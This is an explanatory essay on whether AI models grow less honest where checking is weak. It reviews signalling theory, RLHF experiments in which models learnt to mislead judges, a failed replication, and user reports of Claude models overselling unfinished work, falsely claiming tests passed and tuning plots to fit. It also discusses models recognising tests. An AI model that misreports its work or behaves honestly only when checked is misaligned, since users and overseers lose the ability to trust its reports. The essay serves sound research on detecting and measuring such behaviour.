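| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |

Remaining uncertainty is the share of the original variance in s that the report doesn't remove. Raising the penalty for falsehood makes reports less exaggerated but also less informative, because it leads the sender to repeat the errors in the language. Raising the penalty for deception makes reports more informative, because the sender corrects for those errors, but also more exaggerated, because receivers pay closer attention to reports they find informative.

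The exaggeration does no harm in the model because receivers know its average size and subtract it. Users of a chatbot rarely know how much it tends to overstate, so an exaggeration of nine standard deviations would mislead them badly. Bertomeu and Cheynel don't take that extreme literally. With no penalty for falsehood, the kind of equilibrium they study conveys no information, and as the penalty approaches zero, the cost to the sender grows without limit. They find that the least costly way to get nearly full information is to penalise deception heavily and falsehood moderately. Another option is to add a penalty for reports that are both false and deceptive.

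Penalties for deception are harder to apply, though. An evaluator can check whether "7" is literally true just by rerunning the tests, but judging whether it misleads requires knowing what information the model had about the faulty test and what the reader concluded. So literal truth stays easy to check as models improve, while the penalty that makes reports more informative needs an evaluator who understands the work.

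### Language models with something to sell

Mahmud and colleagues tested how language models handle this mixture of checkable and uncheckable claims. In their game, MixTalk, one model (the sender) describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another (the receiver), which has to estimate the true attributes of what is described. The small version has 12 attributes and the large one has 24, and the receiver has tools that can verify half of them. Each check lowers the receiver's score, and it can make only a few. Each claim the sender makes lowers its own score, and a claim contradicted by a reliable check lowers it further. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking, played both roles.

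The senders differed widely. Kimi did well in the small version by making many false claims, but the receivers caught and penalised it more often in the large version. GPT-4.1-mini stated almost nothing false in either version, so checking whether its statements were true would have found almost nothing wrong, but the model left out more than half of the attributes, weighted by their importance to the sender.

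To isolate the effect of verification, the researchers had Grok play against GPT-5-mini under different rules. When they removed the checks and the costs of making claims, Grok made far more false claims. When the receiver could see the truth of every attribute Grok mentioned, false claims largely disappeared, and Grok left out unfavourable attributes instead. Full checking therefore didn't stop Grok from misleading the receiver in this game, but the receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate with no checks.

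That comparison involves only one pair of models, and the instructions gave the senders a reason to persuade. Nobody trained the models on the game's rewards, so the experiment shows how models respond to incentives described in a prompt, not what they would learn from training.

If silence were bad news, as unravelling requires, receivers should have rated the missing attributes below average. In the large version, where senders left out at least half of the attributes by weight, Kimi, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini rated the missing ones about average overall. This may have been partly reasonable, since senders also stayed silent to avoid the cost of making a claim.

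Receivers could also lose by checking too much. In the small version, GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 0.83, close to the best receiver's 0.86, but it spent 1.03 on checks and finished with an average payoff of −0.20. The researchers then gave Grok, as receiver, a spending limit and a summary of which claims the most successful receivers tended to check. In the large version, its spending on checks fell by almost 19% and its average payoff rose by about 6%.

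## Are models less honest where checking is weak, and does honesty carry over?

The models in the MixTalk game responded to incentives that researchers wrote into a prompt. The erosion forecast is that models will learn habits from training that lead them to mislead people more in areas where their evaluators couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Researchers have tested this by training models on weak and strong checks, and users have reported how models behave on long real-world tasks.

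### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can't rate every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human ratings. They then train the main model to score well with the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the human judges did not. Judges had three minutes for each reading question, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could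 run their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

The table compares the models before and after RLHF. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
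| Reading, with a reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval went to answers that were no better. In the first row, the judges' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. In the earlier worked example, honesty was the better policy only if evaluators caught at least 40% of false claims, so this drop would have favored bluffing. The judges' overall error rate on that task rose to 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

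The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a judge wrote. On the reading task, the model before RLHF sometimes switched mid-argument from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

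Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison matters most for the forecast because only the quality of the check changed.

### A failed replication

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learnt to answer with the same letter about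 98% of the time and to make up an argument for it.

They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it must have depended partly on the older model or how it answered.

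The critics repeated only one of the three setups, and not the study with human judges. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, a milder version of the same fault. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the programming result.

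The forum version also includes a reply from the original team, who say that cutting long inputs is common in training outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended. A reader objected that the 2024 paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and did not mention these restrictions.

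The critics are right that the experiment can't show how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The original model had to pick an answer and defend it, usually without the information it needed, and couldn't say that it didn't know. In terms of the honesty condition, H was zero and the reward model's detection rate was close to zero, so the model could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

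But together, the two experiments support the claim that models are less honest where checking is weak. Training made answers more persuasive when the reward model could not compare them with their source, and more accurate when it could. The critics changed several things at once, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changed only the check. The critics also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

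*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off in four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds also became more common. A developer who measured only false statements would have missed the increase in paltering.

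### Overselling on long tasks

These experiments used small models and short tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described using AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on much longer tasks. He reported that they oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks unlike ordinary software engineering, and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

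In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice to stay compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the rewrite, it said it had not.

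He found this often. A model that had left something out usually admitted it as soon as he asked whether it had followed all the instructions. One model set up some new computers with a script that reported errors, told him the job was done, and acknowledged the errors only when he asked. So a single question was often a quick and effective check, but only for a user who thought to ask it. This resembles the selective disclosure described earlier.

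Greenblatt wrote that he hadn't seen these models lie directly in an obviously intentional way. But he also describes a case where he required a model to print a statement that it had worked through a checklist before it could stop. The model sometimes printed the statement without working through the checklist, and he calls that statement "clearly a lie". The two remarks are compatible if the model was acting out of habit rather than carrying out a plan, which is roughly his view, though the statement was deceptive by the functional definition in either case.

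The models tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check with a program. He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader notices a failed attempt but overlooks a missing one, a model scores better by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking".

Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but not enough. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. His combination of instructions and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He had to design these measures himself for the specific problem, and he expected a general-purpose version to work less well.

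Greenblatt is describing his own experience, without a count of tasks or a control group, and he acknowledges its limits. He gives models unusually hard jobs and often leaves them to work alone for a long time. In many cases he couldn't tell whether a model was misleading him or had failed to notice a problem. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less often, although they found it less competent at loosely specified work.

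He also gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, on tasks similarly hard for the models of that time, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check doesn't help much. If he is right, the problem will shrink first where customers can see it, and overall figures on honesty could improve while the hardest cases stay the same.

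### The replies

Most readers who replied recognised the behaviour but disagreed about what it means. One, who works at an AI company, agreed with the observations but objected to the emphasis. He said current models don't seem to plan around their training, don't seem to strategically cover up their mistakes, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with the last point but was less sure about the first two.

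Another reader compared the models to employees in a large organisation, who also win promotion partly by seeming more competent than they are. The comparison supports the explanation that grading causes the behaviour, since it gives a similar cause for the same behaviour in people. The reader also thought the problem might be easier to fix in AI systems, because developers can change a model with less effort than an organisation.

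A third argued that much of what is hard to check now becomes easier to check later. Six months after a model writes a strategy memo, its readers can see which of its predictions came true. AI companies already receive some of this information through users' later complaints, and could ask for more. This would help with advice whose results show within months, but when results take years, it has the same limits as long-range forecasts.

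One programmer's reply fits the forecast less well. He reported that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in his code and then claimed that the failing test had already been failing. Anyone can check that claim by running the test on the old version, so the detection rate for this excuse is high if somebody runs the check. Perhaps nobody ran this check in training, so the audit rate was too low. Or the model may have learnt to make excuses on harder tasks and carried the habit over to easy ones.

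Another reply quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to help write a theoretical paper. He found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors, and had altered an uncertainty band because the curve wasn't smooth enough. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself. He had the expertise to do so, but a non-expert would have seen only a convincing plot.

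### What developers report

Companies publish their own measurements of a new model in a "system card". Greenblatt quotes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls its best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin". He was sceptical, partly because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had behaved worse than their cards led him to expect. By his reading of the card, Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

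He also doubted that such comparisons are fair, because in his experience models mislead people most on tasks near the limit of their ability. If a company gives each new model the same tasks, they become easier for the newer models, and the rate of misleading reports can fall even if a new model would mislead people just as often at its own limit. Anthropic's claim and Greenblatt's observations could therefore both be accurate. The 20% figure doesn't settle the matter, because it covers tasks chosen to be impossible and doesn't compare work that is easy to check with work that isn't.

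### Two ways the comparison can mislead

Even a careful count of misleading reports could give the wrong answer about the forecast. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do, so a model fails at them more often and has more failures it could hide. Researchers, like evaluators, miss more of the misleading reports on those tasks because the work is hard to check.

Suppose a model fails 10% of its easily checked tasks and 60% of the others, and hides half its failures on each. It will mislead people on 5% of the easily checked tasks and 30% of the others, even though it is equally likely to hide a failure on either kind. Now suppose researchers catch 95% of the misleading reports on easily checked tasks but only 10% on the others. They will find misleading reports on about 5% of the easily checked tasks and 3% of the others, and might conclude that the model is more honest where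 checks are weak.

Researchers can avoid the first error by measuring what share of known failures the model disclosed. To avoid the second, they can either use tasks whose answers they know but the model's usual evaluators would not, or keep the task the same and vary the check used in training, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Did the model believe what it said?

A model that says it has finished a task when it hasn't may be mistaken, or it may be hiding what it knows. The functional definition of deception mostly avoids this distinction, but researchers need it to tell whether honesty carries over from one domain to another. Otherwise, they will mistake a drop in accuracy in the second domain for a drop in honesty.

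*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why it is hard to tell whether a model is lying or writing fiction. Many tests put a model in a fictional situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one, from a benchmark called MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which contradicts the facts in its instructions, but it also described itself snapping to attention and hiding its racing pulse. It seems to have been writing a story about an agent who lies, rather than lying itself.

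In other tests, the instructions may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Counting this as a lie assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini. By contrast, telling a model to stop role-playing nearly always ended the MASK stories, so false statements that look alike can come from very different states.

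Looking only for statements a model believes are false doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Its written reasoning sometimes shows this clearly, as when it writes that it intends to deceive someone. But models don't necessarily write down everything that affects their answers, so labels based on written reasoning would count a deceptive answer as honest if the model didn't write down its intent to deceive.

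A lie detector that works on one kind of deception may not work on another. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learnt to mislead through RLHF. Those models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong. If so, any detector that looks for answers a model represents as wrong would have missed them, even though they misled people.

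### Honest in general, or honest when checked

The strong form of the objection holds only if honesty learnt on checkable claims carries over to claims that can't be checked. A model trained on proofs, tests and resolved forecasts might learn to report what it believes, or it might learn to do so only when someone could catch it being dishonest. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not establish how often training produces this selective honesty.

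Carlsmith, who sorted research by how people evaluate it, argues that researchers can study whether models stay honest where checking is weak. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. When people can't judge an output directly, they can look at how the system behaves elsewhere and ask whether that behaviour is a good guide. Trust in a model therefore depends partly on generalisation, meaning how the model applies what it learnt in one setting to another. Researchers can train a model where checks are strong, then test it where checks are normally weak but they happen to know the answers, to see what carries over.

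He gives the example of training a model to imitate a top researcher called Bob. If the model reliably behaves like Bob, people might trust it on questions where they can't evaluate its work, much as they would trust Bob. Whether this would work is an open question, but he thinks experiments could do much to answer it.

Carlsmith also suggests building up from the easier cases. Experiments on how models generalise are fairly easy to evaluate, because later experiments can test their predictions. If AI systems could do this research reliably, people could use them to run far more of it, then use the results to decide how much to trust AI on philosophical or strategic questions. He also expects companies to have commercial reasons to work on the problem, since they want AI to do biology and product design as well. Greenblatt is less optimistic about commercial pressure, which he expects to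 improve AI's performance on the tasks customers pay for, but not necessarily on the conceptual work that is hardest to check.

A scheming model could behave well in these experiments to gain trust, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and the results would then be most reassuring for the least trustworthy models.

### Models that recognise a test

This problem can arise without scheming if a model recognises signs of a test and behaves differently because of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* tested whether models can recognise such signs by showing several Google models the instructions from MASK and asking whether they would expect to meet them in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing, and found instructions written by real users much more plausible. When asked to guess the writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI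 safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK instructions, but seldom for the real ones.

The models may have noticed the tests only because they were asked, so this shows only that they could recognise them, not that doing so changed their answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI also reported in September 2025 that models notice when they are being evaluated. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that models are getting better at noticing.

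Recognition makes a clean record much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model is honest in general and that it is honest only when checked. A model of the second kind misleads people half the time when it sees no sign of a check. If it recognises a share w of the tester's hidden tests, its chance of passing n of them is

(1 − 0.5(1 − w))ⁿ.

If a model's honesty depends on being checked and it recognises none of the 20 tests (w = 0), its chance of a perfect record is about one in a million, so a perfect record would practically prove that a model is honest in general. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the chance rises to 36%, and after a perfect record the tester should still give a 26% probability that its honesty depends on being checked. If it recognises them all, the tester can't use the results to distinguish it from a model that is honest in general.

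Some evidence suggests that models adjust their honesty to circumstances. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* had 18 models play simple games in which each player chooses between two options. The model chose first, then sent the other player a free message about its choice before that player chose. In one game, a player could win only at the other's expense, so a false message might help. In another, both could get the best result by coordinating, and in a third, nobody could win anything. In a further version, the other player had already chosen, so the message could make no difference.

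All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions without being told to deceive, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests also tended to misreport more. This fits the erosion forecast, but it is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. The experiment also varied what a model could gain by lying, not its chance of getting caught, and many of the models are now old. Still, the results show that a model's honesty in one situation can be a poor guide to its honesty in another where it has more to gain from lying.

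### Habits that spread

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that cheating learnt in training can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes this happening in the environments Anthropic uses to train its real products, where models that learnt to exploit their rewards went on to misbehave in much more serious ways. It adds that researchers have begun to find ways to limit the spread. One is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to disobey.

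This weakens the idea that each domain keeps its own level of honesty. If a model learns to bluff on tasks with weak checks, it may also bluff on tasks with strong checks, like the model that made excuses about failing tests. Developers would then have to worry about the weakest checks in training as well as the average strength of the checks.

But the same result gives supporters of the strong objection some hope. It shows that models carry general tendencies from one domain to another, so honesty might spread too. Still, a model that cheats has broken a rule and may go on to break others, while a model that tells the truth under a reliable check has only done what was rewarded most, and a model that is honest only when checked would do the same.

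*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is positive about current models but argues that researchers have seen only the easy version of this problem. People can still review what models do and see whether they have behaved badly, and the models that misbehaved were easy to catch, often because they wrote down their reasons. Greenblatt's examples are also of the easy version, since he could eventually tell that the work was incomplete. They show what happens when graders in training don't look closely enough, but they don't cover faults that nobody could find by looking.

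Its proposed remedies include training models to report their own intentions and knowledge accurately, and reading a model's internal activity directly. A more capable model may get better at behaving well in a test, but it isn't clear that it would get better at doing so without thinking about the test. The detector's failure in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that such readings may miss the cases that matter.

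### What would settle the question

A direct test would compare two copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy to report its failures on tasks with reliable checks, and train the other on the same tasks without rewarding such reports. They would then give both copies work that looks impossible to check but isn't, such as a research question that specialists have answered without publishing the result, or a long argument with a planted flaw. Finally, they would measure the share of known failures that each copy discloses.

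If training raises the share of failures a model discloses by C on the checked tasks and by U on the others, the ratio U/C measures how much of the gain in honesty carried over. Suppose the untrained copy discloses 30% of its failures everywhere, and the trained copy discloses 90% on checked tasks. The ratio is 0.9 if the trained copy discloses 84% on the other tasks, and 0.1 if it discloses 36%.

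A ratio near 1 would support the strong form of the objection, provided the trained copy did no worse when researchers removed every sign of a test. A ratio near 0 would support the erosion forecast in domains without a good check. It would not count against the moderate form of the objection, since the model would still be honest where checks worked. A negative ratio would be worse than either side expects, because it would mean that honesty training had taught the model to hide more wherever it thought nobody could check.

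Researchers would also have to repeat the test on stronger models. The forecast is that the gap will widen, so a high ratio that fell with each new generation would support it, while a ratio that stayed high as models outgrew their evaluators would be strong evidence against it. The planted flaws would have to get harder to find as the models improved, and the people planting them would still need to know where each flaw was.
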